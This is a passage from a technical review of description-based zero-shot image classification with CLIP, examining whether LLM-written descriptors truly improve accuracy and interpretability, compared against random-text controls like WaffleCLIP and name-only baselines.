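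A description can be correct without helping to tell images apart. With descriptions from the smallest Llama 2, an openly available language model, FuDD reached 37.78% accuracy on EuroSAT using the largest CLIP model, compared with 56.82% for a single name template. Esfandiarpoor and Bach inspected a sample of the descriptions and judged 82% of them correct, but only 19% of the pairs helped to distinguish the images. Permanent crop land, for example, was described as "a type of land cover with cropland". They then trained Llama 2 further on GPT-3.5's descriptions of ImageNet categories, which include no satellite images. The share of useful pairs rose to 48% and accuracy rose to 61.19%. The new descriptions of crop land mention a brownish colour, a rough texture and a geometric shape.

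| | Menon and Vondrick | CuPL | FuDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for CLIP | name and one short phrase | full sentence, often with several features | caption about one characteristic, paired with a rival's |
| Texts per category | one short list | 50 for ImageNet | depends on the candidates |
| Combination | mean of separate similarities | one averaged vector | one averaged vector |
| What a user can read | a score for each phrase | a score for each sentence, if kept | a contrast with a named rival, if the captions are scored separately |

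Short phrases are the most convenient of the three for someone who wants to read and edit the criteria. FuDD's pairs are more informative when the choice is between only a few categories.

### Descriptors in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Xue and colleagues still presented this basic method as the representative way to add descriptions to CLIP, but the instructions to the language model have become more detailed. *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026) tells the language model that its phrases are for CLIP and will complete the text "A photo of {name} with {concept}". The model is to give concrete and distinct concepts, preferably of no more than six words each, and to avoid generic ones.

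Other methods generate more descriptors than they need and keep the best. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) selects descriptions by estimating how informative each one is. In an earlier method by Han and colleagues, a language model repeatedly replaces the least useful descriptors and combines promising lists, using CLIP's accuracy and most frequent confusions as feedback. This feedback comes from images with known categories, so the resulting lists are not strictly zero-shot, even though CLIP's weights never change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) includes descriptors from ESCHER, a similar iterative method, in its comparison of descriptor sets.

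A bigger change is to base the descriptors on images. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images and text and outputs text, describe ten sample images of each category, one at a time. A language model then merged the ten descriptions into one, keeping the features that were common and distinctive. For the crested auklet, a seabird, the merged description includes a white stripe near the base of the orange beak, which an older description had left out.

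They tested the new descriptions on a smaller Qwen model that chooses among written options. Without category names in the text, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 30.6% on birds and from 50.7% to 63.8% on food, but fell slightly on cars. The descriptions therefore suit that model, but CLIP may respond to them differently. The method also needs ten labeled images for each list, despite the "zero-shot" in the title.

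*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) uses the target images to choose attributes from existing collections. Changing the selection method changed accuracy, even when the attributes available to choose from stayed the same. Selecting attributes this way can leave out features that are typical of a category but absent from the target images.

Using images to generate descriptions can introduce other problems. *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) compares the attributes that several vision-language models list when given only a concept's name (25 answers per concept) with those they list when given the name and an image. Adding an image generally led to more physical terms for animal breeds and fewer sensory terms for food. This should help a classifier that works from photographs, since taste and smell are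 invisible. But for some concepts the attributes also depended on whether the image focused on the subject or showed it in a situation, even when the model recognized the subject correctly. Someone who generates a tiger's descriptors from jungle photographs should therefore check whether any of them describe the jungle instead of the tiger.

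## Reading the per-descriptor scores

A description-based classifier scores every descriptor as well as every category. Menon and Vondrick suggest explaining why the model chose a category by checking which of that category's descriptors scored high. One of their own examples shows why this isn't enough.

### Four dishes

On their project page, Menon and Vondrick list four dishes with a score for each descriptor. The table shortens the descriptors and gives the scores on the × 100 scale.

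| Category | Descriptor scores | Mean, recomputed | Mean, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| breakfast burrito | 32.2 eggs; 31.8 flour tortilla; 31.5 vegetables; 31.4 salsa; 31.1 hot sauce; 31.0 meat; 30.7 cheese | 31.39 | 31.4 |
| ceviche | 28.7 onions, peppers and cilantro; 28.5 seafood dish; 28.2 avocado, lime or chili garnish; 28.0 fish, shrimp or squid; 27.6 marinated in citrus juice | 28.20 | 28.17 |
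| cannoli | 27.6 chocolate chips; 25.4 Italian pastry; 25.0 tube-shaped shell; 25.0 sweetened ricotta; 24.7 fried dough | 25.54 | 25.54 |
| bibimbap | 25.2 kimchi on the side; 24.5 vegetables, meat or egg on top; 21.6 gochujang (chili paste); 21.6 bowl of rice | 23.23 | 23.22 |

The means agree up to rounding. The dishes appear in descending order of score, so all four lists probably belong to one photograph. If so, the classifier's answer is "breakfast burrito", which scores 3.2 points above ceviche, 5.9 above cannoli and 8.2 above bibimbap. The scores alone don't establish whether the photograph really shows a burrito.

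"Chocolate chips" under cannoli and "marinated in citrus juice" under ceviche both score 27.6, though a photograph of a burrito would normally show neither. A raw score of 27.6 is therefore not evidence that the feature is in the picture.

A higher threshold doesn't help much. If we count a feature as present when it scores above 30, every burrito descriptor passes and every other descriptor fails, so the threshold only repeats the category decision. The ingredient results are also odd, since eggs, vegetables and meat all pass on the burrito list, but "topped with vegetables, meat, and/or an egg" fails on the bibimbap list by more than 5 points.

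A descriptor's category accounts for about 91% of the variance among the 21 scores. This could be because each descriptor text includes the category name, which raises or lowers all the scores in that category together. But a photograph that clearly showed every ingredient of a burrito might produce the same pattern, so these scores alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Some descriptors don't name a feature that could be present or absent in a photograph. The descriptors for "buckle" on the same project page include "can be decorated or plain", which is true of every buckle. Those for "hummingbird" include "wings that move very quickly", which a still photograph can show only indirectly. If "buckle, which can be decorated or plain" scores high, the most likely reason is the word "buckle".

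### What the breakdown guarantees

Let **v** be the image embedding and let **t**₁ to **t**ₙ be the embeddings of a category's *n* descriptor texts, all of length one. The category's score is

$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_i=\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{m}_c,\qquad \mathbf{m}_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{t}_i$$

The same rearrangement lets the CLIP team store one vector for 80 templates. It also guarantees that the descriptor scores account exactly for the category score. This is an advantage over a heatmap, which is made only after the decision.

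The right-hand side, however, shows that the classifier's decisions depend on the descriptors only through their average, **m**_c. One could compute this vector for each category, discard the texts, and get the same answer for every image. The classifier is therefore linear, with one fixed vector per category, like the name-based one.

Such a classifier never determines whether an individual feature is present, so it can't require any feature. A point gained on "long tail" makes up for a point lost on "stripes", so an image of a tiger without stripes can still be classified as a tiger if the other descriptors score high enough. The classifier also can't give one feature more weight when another is missing.

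Different lists can also lead to the same decisions. Picture two descriptor embeddings as the legs of a pair of compasses, with their average running down the middle. Turning the compasses about this middle line moves both legs but leaves the average where it was. For some image, descriptor scores of 29 and 27 might become 28 and 28, while the category score stays at 28. The explanation would change although the classifier behaved exactly as before. (There may be no English phrases with the new embeddings, so this is a point about the mathematics more than a practical hazard.)

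The classifier is also very close to a prompt ensemble such as CuPL, whose score is the same average divided by the length of **m**_c. This length depends on how similar the descriptor texts are to each other:

$$\|\mathbf{m}_c\|^2=\frac{1}{n}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\bar{r}$$

Here *r̄* is the average similarity between two different descriptor texts of the same category. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between CLIP prompts. If descriptor texts fall in the same range, the average vector of a category with five descriptors has a length between 0.87 and 0.96.

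Differences in length between categories can change a decision, as in the CuPL example, but the effect on accuracy is small. In *Descriptor and Word Soups*, Liao, Tsiligkaridis and Kulis (2023) tried both ways of scoring Menon and Vondrick's descriptors with CLIP ViT-B/16. ImageNet accuracy was 68.6% when they averaged the scores and 68.2% when they averaged the embeddings. Across ten other datasets, mean accuracy was 65.42% and 65.63%, respectively.

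A prompt ensemble's score can be split into separate scores just as exactly as a description-based score can. The 80 hand-written templates yield 80 scores, but nobody would take the score for "a tattoo of a hen" as part of the reason a photograph was classified as a hen. Descriptor scores are more informative than template scores only if they respond to the features that the descriptors name, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they do.

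### An additive score and an explained one

Menon and Vondrick call their model "explainable by construction". They claim, for example, that a user can tell that stripes, and not a tail, led the model to choose "tiger". This assumes that the category score is the average of the descriptor scores, which is true by definition. It also assumes that the score for "tiger, which has stripes" measures the stripes, but the construction provides no support for this. CLIP could give this text a high score because of the animal's face, the jungle, or anything else it associates with the word "tiger".

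With the per-descriptor scores, anyone can check the total and see which descriptors scored high. But if every prompt includes the category name, a score doesn't show how much of it comes from the name and how much from the described feature, even when the descriptor mentions only one specific feature.

Menon and Vondrick partly acknowledge this. They compare their work with an earlier classifier that matches images to typical training examples. They note that a black-box network estimates each similarity in that classifier, but the user can see which examples it used and how much each contributed to the decision. They describe their own use of descriptors as similar. This is a fair account of what their method provides, and is more modest than the claim about the stripes.

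Putting the category name in every text makes the descriptor scores harder to interpret, because the shared name makes all of a category's scores correlated. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* leaves the name out when scoring attributes for this reason.

A descriptor's score also differs from its influence on the decision, although *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) states that the higher a descriptor's similarity, the greater its influence. Every descriptor on a list has the same weight, and the scores differ so little that each of ceviche's five descriptors supplies between 19.6% and 20.4% of the total. A descriptor with a high score can even lower its category's average. The burrito descriptor "cheese" scores 30.7, higher than any descriptor of the other three dishes, but deleting it would raise the burrito's average from 31.39 to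 31.50.

### Subtracting the name

A more careful reading compares each score with what the name achieves by itself.

1. Score the image against the category name alone, worded as in the descriptor texts but with the descriptor left off.
2. Subtract this from each descriptor's score to see what the descriptor added.
3. Score the same descriptors under the names of close rivals, and subtract each rival's own name score.
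4. Explain the winner's margin over a rival instead of its score.

The following numbers are invented. The photograph shows a tiger, and the closest competing category is "leopard". The figures in brackets are the differences from the results for the name alone.

| Text after the name | tiger | leopard |
|---|---|---|
| (name alone) | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| which has stripes | 28.4 (+1.4) | 25.2 (+1.2) |
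| which has a long tail | 27.2 (+0.2) | 24.3 (+0.3) |
| which has sharp claws | 26.9 (−0.1) | 24.2 (+0.2) |
| which has spots | 26.3 (−0.7) | 23.5 (−0.5) |

The tiger's list contains stripes, tail and claws, with raw scores of 28.4, 27.2 and 26.9. Subtracting the baseline of 27.0 leaves 1.4 points for the stripes, 0.2 for the tail and −0.1 for the claws. Someone who saw only the raw scores would probably conclude that CLIP had found all three features.

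The difference has an exact meaning. If **t**_c is the embedding of the name alone and **t**_{c,d} is the embedding of the name with the descriptor, then

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_{c,d}-\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_{c}=\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{t}_{c,d}-\mathbf{t}_{c})$$

so the subtraction measures how well the image agrees with the shift that the extra words produced in the text embedding. The meaning of the descriptor is only one cause of that shift. A longer text also gives the name less prominence, and the grammar changes too. A difference of −0.1 for the claws is therefore weak evidence that they are out of view.

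These differences are likely to be small. Xue and colleagues measured what happens when the correct category name comes with a descriptor that doesn't fit it, such as "a bird with blue wheels" for a picture of a bird. On average over six datasets, the fitting descriptor scored 0.23 points higher than the mismatched one. The gap between right and wrong names on the same datasets was about 25 times as large, at 5.91 points. The descriptor's effect was largest on Caltech, a collection of assorted objects, at 0.79 points. On flowers, the mismatched descriptors scored 0.10 points higher than the fitting ones.

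Particular descriptors could have larger effects than the average of 0.23. If some of the mismatched descriptors came from similar categories, many would have been true of the image anyway, since different flowers often have petals of the same colour. This might explain why the effect was larger for assorted objects than for flowers or pets. But the average is well below the 1.1 points that separate the highest and lowest ceviche descriptors, so we can't infer much from the order of descriptors on a list.

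### Phrases that raise every score

Even a clear gain over the name alone may have nothing to do with the image. Liao and colleagues added "which can vary in size from small to large" to all 1,000 ImageNet names, and the average similarity between images and their correct texts rose from 30.1 to 31.5 on the × 100 scale. The phrase is true of almost anything and describes no visible feature.

Nonsense can have the same effect. Adding the words "soviet vbulletin inexpensive" raised the average similarity to the correct texts by 1.9 points and to the texts for wrong categories by 2.2 points, so the gap narrowed. Other phrases lowered the scores. "Which is a boat with sails" reduced the average similarity on pet photographs by 2.9 points, as it should. The next section covers whether random text can improve accuracy.

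Rewording a descriptor can therefore change its score by as much as the scores within a typical list differ. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that descriptors with similar meanings can perform differently because CLIP's training data covers some phrases much better than others. The low score for gochujang in the bibimbap list could mean that the photograph shows no chili paste, or that few of CLIP's training captions used the word.

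One can correct for this by measuring how much a descriptor adds to the score on a varied set of other photographs, which don't need labels. Suppose "which has stripes" adds 1.0 point to the tiger text's score on average, including for photographs without stripes. Then only 0.4 of the 1.4 points in the invented example are specific to the image. Photographs that differ only in the feature would be better still, because ordinary pictures with and without stripes may differ in many other ways.

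### The same descriptor under another name

The third step changes only the name, keeping the image and the descriptor the same. In the invented table, "which has stripes" raises the score by 1.4 points under "tiger" and by 1.2 under "leopard", so the gain hardly depends on the name. This is consistent with CLIP responding to the stripes, but a phrase that raises every score would produce the same result. The check on other photographs helps distinguish the two explanations.

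Suppose instead that the stripes descriptor added 1.4 points under "tiger" and nothing under "leopard". This would suggest that the gain comes from the combination of words. For example, captions that mention stripes may accompany especially typical pictures of tigers. "Tiger, which has stripes" might then match a typical tiger better than the name alone does, even if the stripes aren't clear. But the text encoder may also handle "leopard, which has stripes" poorly, in which case the missing gain is little evidence about what is in the image. The comparison works best for descriptors that are plausible for both categories, such as a long tail.

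The food scores nearly provide such a comparison. Eggs, vegetables and meat average 31.6 on the burrito list, while the bibimbap descriptor that mentions the same ingredients scores 24.5. Both lists probably describe the same photograph, so the visibility of the ingredients can hardly explain the 7-point gap. The wordings do differ, and an egg on top of rice looks different from an egg in a tortilla. But the gap is similar to the 8.2-point gap between the two categories overall, which suggests that most of it comes from the name.

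Comparing each descriptor with the average of its own list makes the bibimbap topping look like a better match than the three burrito ingredients. The topping is 1.3 points above the bibimbap average, and the ingredients are 0.2 points above the burrito average. These averages are only a rough substitute for the name scores, because they include the descriptors being compared.

### Explaining the margin

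The classifier chooses the category with the highest score, so an explanation of the choice has to account for differences between categories. If *b_c* is the score of the name alone and *ā_c* is the average amount that the category's descriptors add, the margin of category *c* over a rival *r* is

$$s(c,x)-s(r,x)=(b_c-b_r)+(\bar{a}_c-\bar{a}_r)$$

In the invented example, the leopard's list has spots instead of stripes. The tiger's three descriptors average 27.5 and the leopard's average 24.0, a margin of 3.5 points. The names alone account for 3.0 of those points and the descriptors for the other 0.5.

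Of the descriptors' half-point, the stripes contribute 0.47 in the tiger's favour (a third of 1.4), and the spots contribute another 0.17 because they lower the leopard's score. The tail and claws, which are on both lists, together take away 0.13. Although the raw scores of 28.4, 27.2 and 26.9 don't show it, CLIP already favoured "tiger" on the name, the stripes and lack of spots strengthened that preference slightly, and the tail and claws made almost no difference.

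A descriptor that applies to both categories adds to both scores, so most of its effect cancels. "Sailing through the air" therefore does much more to separate an albatross from a penguin than "is a seabird", which applies to both. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to choose descriptors. Its method finds the most likely categories for an image, then measures how well each descriptor matches a few labelled photographs of every candidate. It keeps the descriptors whose scores for one candidate most exceed those for the others. These descriptors usually separate two categories, and the margin for a single photograph shows whether they did so in that photograph.

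The division of the margin between names and descriptors depends on the choice of baseline text, while the breakdown into descriptor scores does not. The classifier never scores "tiger" by itself, and a different baseline, such as "a photo of a tiger", would move some of the margin from one part to the other. The effects of phrases that raise every score do not cancel when the two lists contain different phrases, as with stripes and spots, so the correction from other photographs still matters.

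The same reading applies when a user asks why the classifier rejected a category. Menon and Vondrick explain a rejection by the low scores of the category's descriptors, as they did for the albatross. But the descriptors of bibimbap may score low because the photograph lacks rice and chili paste, or because the photograph is a poor match for the word "bibimbap". In the second case, the four low descriptor scores reflect only the low score of the category name.

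## Whether the accuracy gain comes from the descriptors

Descriptors can make CLIP more accurate, but the gain may not come from CLIP finding the described features in the image. The gain shrinks when the name-based prompts are better, and random text can produce most or all of what remains. Menon and Vondrick reported a gain for every dataset and encoder they tried, ranging over eight datasets and four encoders from 0.38 points on birds to 7.18 points on satellite images. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the gain averaged 3.4 points, and ImageNet accuracy was 62.97% with descriptors and 58.46% with category names.

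### How much depends on the baseline

Menon and Vondrick use the embedding of the category name as their baseline, whereas Roth and colleagues start both kinds of text with "A photo of a". Menon and Vondrick also compare the two procedures in their appendix, using all 80 of the CLIP team's templates for both. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/32.

| Comparison | Names | Descriptors | Gain (points) |
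|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick, main result | 58.46% | 62.97% | 4.51 |
| Roth and colleagues, "A photo of a" in both | 62.01% | 63.12% | 1.11 |
| Menon and Vondrick, 80 templates in both | 63.37% | 63.76% | 0.39 |

Descriptor accuracy is almost the same in the first two rows, so the gain shrinks because accuracy with names rises by 3.55 points. Radford and colleagues gained only 1.3 points from the template, so the two baselines probably differ in some other way too. Over all eight datasets, the average gain from descriptors for ViT-B/32 falls from 3.4 points to 1.2. It drops from 4.32 to 0.20 on Food101 but grows from 0.62 to 1.19 on the CUB bird dataset.

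With 80 templates, adding descriptors raises accuracy by between 0.28 and 0.47 percentage points for all four encoders. For ViT-B/32, that means about 195 more of the 50,000 test images are classified correctly. Menon and Vondrick point out that nobody tuned these templates for use with descriptors, so better ones might help more. But names alone with the 80 templates were already more accurate than descriptors in a single wording for all four encoders. *CARPRT* (2026), which studies how to weight templates, describes zero-shot accuracy as highly sensitive to the choice of template. A gain over one weak wording is therefore poor evidence that descriptors help.

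### Random text in place of descriptors

Even with matching templates, about one point of the gain remains. To test whether it depends on what the descriptors mean, Roth and colleagues replaced them with nonsense, a method they call WaffleCLIP. A text might read "A photo of a hen, which has" followed by random words such as "foot loud" or random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m". The average length of the dataset's category names determines the length of the nonsense. WaffleCLIP gives every category the same 30 random endings, half made of words and half of characters, and averages the scores as usual.

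| Encoder | Names | Descriptors | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 57.34% | 58.56% | 58.57% |
| ViT-L/14 | 67.34% | 69.14% | 68.95% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.51% | 54.77% | 54.20% |

Averaged over Menon and Vondrick's eight datasets, random text matches the descriptors with ViT-B/32, and it beats them on five of the eight. The descriptors keep a small lead with the other two encoders, but the kind of random text makes at least as large a difference. With ResNet-50, random words alone reached 55.24%, better than the descriptors, while random characters alone reached 53.79%.

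The comparison favours random text in one respect, since 30 wordings per category is more than most descriptor lists contain. This probably doesn't matter much, because Roth and colleagues got similar accuracy with half or double that number, and even a single pair of random texts gave higher accuracy than the category names alone.

On three further datasets, the descriptors beat random text only for aircraft, with 26.94% accuracy against 25.66% (names alone reached 24.99%). Some of the aircraft descriptors were for the wrong object. GPT-3 gave the Airbus A300 "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", as if it were a camera, and described the Tornado, a fighter jet, as a funnel-shaped cloud. On Stanford Cars, the descriptors lowered accuracy from 58.54% to 57.08%. Roth and colleagues suspect that different car models from one manufacturer received the same generic descriptions, which moved their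 embeddings too close together.

Three harder versions of ImageNet contain, respectively, artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs that tend to fool classifiers. Random text raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 points on each. Descriptors raised it by 0.4 points on sketches and lowered it on the other two.

### Why meaningless text can help

A plausible explanation is that any single wording suits some category names better than others. Suppose we split the score of category *c* with wording *r* into three parts:

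$$s(c,r) = b_c + a_r + n_{c,r}$$

Here *b_c* is how well the image fits the category regardless of wording, *a_r* is how much the wording raises or lowers every category, and *n_{c,r}* is the quirk of that particular name in that particular wording. If all categories use the same wordings, *a_r* cancels when we compare them. The quirks remain, but averaging over more wordings shrinks them. If the quirks are unrelated, averaging over 30 wordings reduces their typical size by a factor of √30, about 5.5.

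Suppose a photograph of a hen has a *b* of 27.0 for "hen" and 26.0 for "owl". If the usual template lowers "hen" by 0.8 and raises "owl" by 0.6, the scores become 26.2 and 26.6, and CLIP classifies the photograph as an owl. Averaging over 30 wordings reduces shifts of this size to between 0.1 and 0.2 points, so CLIP usually classifies the photograph correctly, even if none of the added words describe a hen.

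Roth and colleagues also tried adding the noise directly to the embeddings. They embedded each name in the usual template, generated 30 random vectors around the result, and averaged the scores. Very small amounts of noise did not change accuracy, and larger amounts reduced it. The explanation above predicts this, because the random vectors are centred on the embedding of one wording, so their average moves back towards that embedding, including its quirks. Changing the words makes the text encoder process the name afresh each time, which produces different quirks to average.

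### Shared, shuffled and swapped descriptors

Random characters differ from descriptors in many ways besides meaning, so Roth and colleagues also ran controls using phrases that GPT-3 generated. The averages below are for ViT-B/32 on the same eight datasets.

| Text added to each name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The category's own descriptors | 58.56% |
| One random set of descriptors, shared by all categories | 58.16% |
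| The category's own descriptors with the words shuffled | 57.55% |
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| A different random set of descriptors for each category | 56.82% |
| The full list of another category | 55.03% |

A shared random set has as many descriptors as an average list, drawn from anywhere in the dataset. Its accuracy is within 0.4 points of that of the correct descriptors, and EuroSAT accounts for the whole difference. On the other seven datasets, the shared set averages 60.79% and the correct descriptors average 60.74%.

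Giving each category a different random set lowers accuracy by another 1.3 points. This also fits the explanation above, because *a_r* cancels only if all categories use the same wordings. With five times as many descriptors per category, accuracy recovers to 58.02%. Some of the loss may instead come from descriptors that don't apply to the category, and this experiment can't separate the two causes.

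Shuffling keeps a category's vocabulary but breaks up phrases like "long tail". It lowers accuracy by one point on average, and about two-thirds of that drop comes from EuroSAT and Describable Textures.

Swapping whole lists of descriptors between categories lowers accuracy the most, probably because all the descriptors in a list then suggest the same wrong category and their effects no longer average out. The result varies widely by dataset.

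| Dataset | Names | Own descriptors | Another category's descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.01% | 63.12% | 59.62% |
| ImageNetV2 (new test photographs) | 54.71% | 55.82% | 52.51% |
| CUB | 51.28% | 52.47% | 52.52% |
| EuroSAT | 40.78% | 43.29% | 33.63% |
| Places365 | 39.12% | 40.47% | 35.52% |
| Food101 | 82.59% | 82.79% | 81.71% |
| Oxford Pets | 85.06% | 86.54% | 86.28% |
| Describable Textures | 43.18% | 43.99% | 38.42% |

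Swapping the descriptor lists between categories lowers accuracy by 3.5 points on ImageNet, by about 5 on scenes and textures, and by almost 10 on EuroSAT, so the content of the descriptors clearly affects CLIP's decisions on these datasets. EuroSAT has only ten categories, so its result depends heavily on which lists are swapped, and its standard deviation is 4.2 points.

On CUB, descriptors swapped between categories work as well as the right ones. The same is true with ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50, where the swap changes accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Swapped lists still beat names alone by 1.2 points on both birds and pets, so most of the gain on those datasets can't depend on matching descriptions to the correct categories. Perhaps the lists for different birds are too similar for a swap to matter, or CLIP can't detect the features that separate the species.

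The drops on the other datasets don't prove that CLIP uses visual features either. Roth and colleagues note that descriptors often contain words closely tied to their category. The ceviche list, for example, includes "a dish of seafood". When attached to "cannoli", this phrase contradicts the name, which could lower the score even if CLIP recognised none of the ingredients in the picture.

### Broad concepts

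Roth and colleagues also tested a simpler way of adding meaning. They asked GPT-3 what the category names in a dataset had in common, then put the answer, such as "food" or "breed", into the prompt "A photo of a {concept}: a {name}". This automates what the CLIP team did by hand with "a type of pet". They left the concept out when GPT-3's answer was too general, such as "object", as they did for ImageNet and the textures.

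With ViT-B/32, adding a concept to the prompt raised average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, slightly above the 58.56% achieved with descriptors, even though it changed the prompts for only five of the eight datasets. Accuracy improved most on EuroSAT, from 40.78% to 48.86%, with the concept "land use".

Swapping the concepts between datasets shows that their meaning matters more for some datasets than for others. Accuracy on pets was 86.73% with "breed" but at most 83.65% with any other concept, lower than with no concept. For dishes, accuracy was 84.66% with "food" and 79.41% with "breed". But accuracy on satellite images reached 47.81% even with "food", so most of the improvement there doesn't require a suitable concept. Accuracy on birds was slightly higher with "land use" than with "bird".

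### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different decisions. If a baseline gets 80 of 100 images right, one classifier might correct two of its errors and change nothing else, while another corrects eight and introduces six new ones. Both would be 82% accurate. Roth and colleagues counted such changes and found that descriptors both corrected and introduced significantly more errors than random text did, even on EuroSAT and Food101, where random text was more accurate.

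The larger number of changes shows that descriptors don't act just like random text, but it is weak evidence that CLIP uses the features they describe. Descriptors differ between categories, so they shift the categories' scores relative to each other whether or not the descriptors are correct. The random texts are the same for every category, so much of their effect cancels. Counting the changes caused by swapped descriptor lists would be a better comparison. Roth and colleagues attribute the effect of descriptors partly to "a different form of structured noise ensembling".

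With ViT-L/14, descriptors alone averaged 69.14% accuracy, random text alone 68.95%, and both together 69.53%. Adding more random text brought diminishing returns, so the extra wordings probably don't explain all of this improvement. With ViT-B/32, combining random text, descriptors and broad concepts gave 60.21%, the highest average in that comparison. Without the descriptors, the average recomputed from the individual datasets is about 59.7% (the printed average is 59.47%), so the descriptors add about half a point, most of it on EuroSAT.

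The evidence that CLIP uses the described features is more promising for textures. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on Describable Textures was 52.87% with names, 53.94% with random text, 55.16% with a shared random set of descriptors, and 56.60% with the correct ones. The correct descriptors beat the shared random set by 1.4 points, about three times the standard deviation between random sets, so part of the gain seems to depend on giving each texture its own description.

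Ma and colleagues argue that descriptions help if they are well chosen. They used labelled photographs to choose five of Menon and Vondrick's descriptors for each likely category, and kept the category name in the text. This was more accurate than random text on five of seven datasets, by 3.5 points on birds and 5.7 on textures, but 1.7 points less accurate on ImageNet. The labelled photographs give their method information that WaffleCLIP doesn't use. A fairer control would use the same photographs to select the best random texts, but their comparison with names included doesn't have one. Esfandiarpoor and Bach avoid this problem by comparing two equally large sets of captions, and they found that the distinguishing features raised accuracy by about 0.9 points.

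An accuracy gain doesn't prove that CLIP used the described features, because text that describes nothing can produce the same gain. But CLIP may still use those features. The correct descriptors might supply real information and lose some of the benefit because their wordings differ between categories. Roth and colleagues' controls are compatible with this. Accuracy was 56.82% when each category had a different random set of descriptors, and 58.56% with the correct descriptors, which also differ between categories. Assigning descriptors correctly therefore added 1.7 points, though some of that could come from avoiding misleading words.

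Anyone testing a new set of descriptors should therefore use the same template for names and descriptors, and include random text and swapped lists. Reporting each dataset separately also helps, because EuroSAT can dominate an average. Descriptor accuracy on EuroSAT with ViT-B/32 is 48.94% in Menon and Vondrick's paper, 47.33% in Ma and colleagues' and 43.29% in Roth and colleagues'.

### Repeats in 2025 and 2026

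Most of these results come from CLIP models released in 2021, and newer encoders are much more accurate with names alone. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports 85.01% on ImageNet for a large SigLIP 2 model. It also reports 77.01% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, higher than the 76.16% that Menon and Vondrick reached with descriptors on the same encoder.

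*Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* repeats the comparison with ViT-B/32 and finds that Menon and Vondrick's method beats names on eight of nine datasets. The gain on CUB is 14 points, but the baseline there is only 38.54%, compared with 51.28% in Roth and colleagues' results. With a newer ViT-L/14, trained on the LAION-2B collection of captioned images, the method falls below names on six of eight datasets. Many of the differences are small, such as the 0.8-point loss on pets, which amounts to six of 742 test images. The average over the eight datasets is 70.7% with names and 70.6% with descriptors. Pratt and colleagues' longer CuPL sentences beat names on six of the eight.

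Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, still find a gain with OpenAI's ResNet-50. Average accuracy over eleven datasets is 56.0% with names, 58.7% with Menon and Vondrick's descriptors and 60.4% with CuPL sentences. Almost half of the descriptors' 2.7-point gain comes from EuroSAT, where they raise accuracy from 24.2% to 37.6%.

That improvement may not extend to satellite images in general. *Beyond Templates* (2026) tests several vision-language models on satellite and aerial datasets and finds that descriptions from a language model don't consistently outperform templates written for the domain. The paper suggests that the descriptions vary in ways that don't help separate the categories.

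Putting a long description into a single text can noticeably lower accuracy. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a broad concept and a field-guide description of about 77 tokens to each CUB name. Accuracy falls from 57.18% to 50.07% with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and from 88.80% to 84.77% with DFN5B ViT-H/14, a larger and more recent model. Adding the concept alone lowers accuracy by about one point. This method differs from averaging short descriptors because one embedding has to represent both the name and the whole description.

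These four comparisons of descriptions with names or templates suggest that the gain is less dependable on newer encoders. None of them reports a result for random text, so they can't show whether the gain, where it occurs, comes from the described features.

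## Scoring descriptors without the category name

If CLIP finds the described features in an image, the descriptors should help identify the category even when its name is missing from the text. The random text that Roth and colleagues used can't do this because it was the same for every category, so without the names all categories would get the same score.

### ImageNet without the names

*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* reports a test of the ResNet-50 version of CLIP with Menon and Vondrick's descriptors. Each text first included the category name, as usual, and then only the descriptor.

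| Test images | Name alone | Name and descriptors | Descriptors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.31% | 59.47% | 15.50% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 49.39% | 52.84% | 14.00% |
| Sketches | 31.58% | 33.75% | 9.60% |
| Photographs that tend to fool classifiers | 20.92% | 23.51% | 8.57% |
| Artistic renditions | 58.10% | 57.32% | 17.91% |

Removing the category names lowers ImageNet accuracy by 44 points, compared with about 4 for removing the descriptors. The descriptors' actual contribution is probably smaller still, because the name-only texts here have no template. On ImageNetV2, adding "A photo of a" to the bare names raises accuracy to 51.34%, an increase more than half as large as the gain from descriptors.

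Still, 15.5% is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories, so the descriptors carry information about the category. Some of this information may not concern visual features. A phrase like "a dish of seafood" narrows the choice by giving the kind of object, without describing what it looks like.

In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this information depends on giving each category the right descriptors. On the CUB bird dataset, they replaced every descriptor with one from an arbitrary other species. Accuracy fell only from 53.78% to 52.88% when the text included the species names. Without the names, it fell from 5.89% to 0.59%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance among 200 species. So the correct descriptors help CLIP tell birds apart, but only a little, and including the names masks most of the effect.

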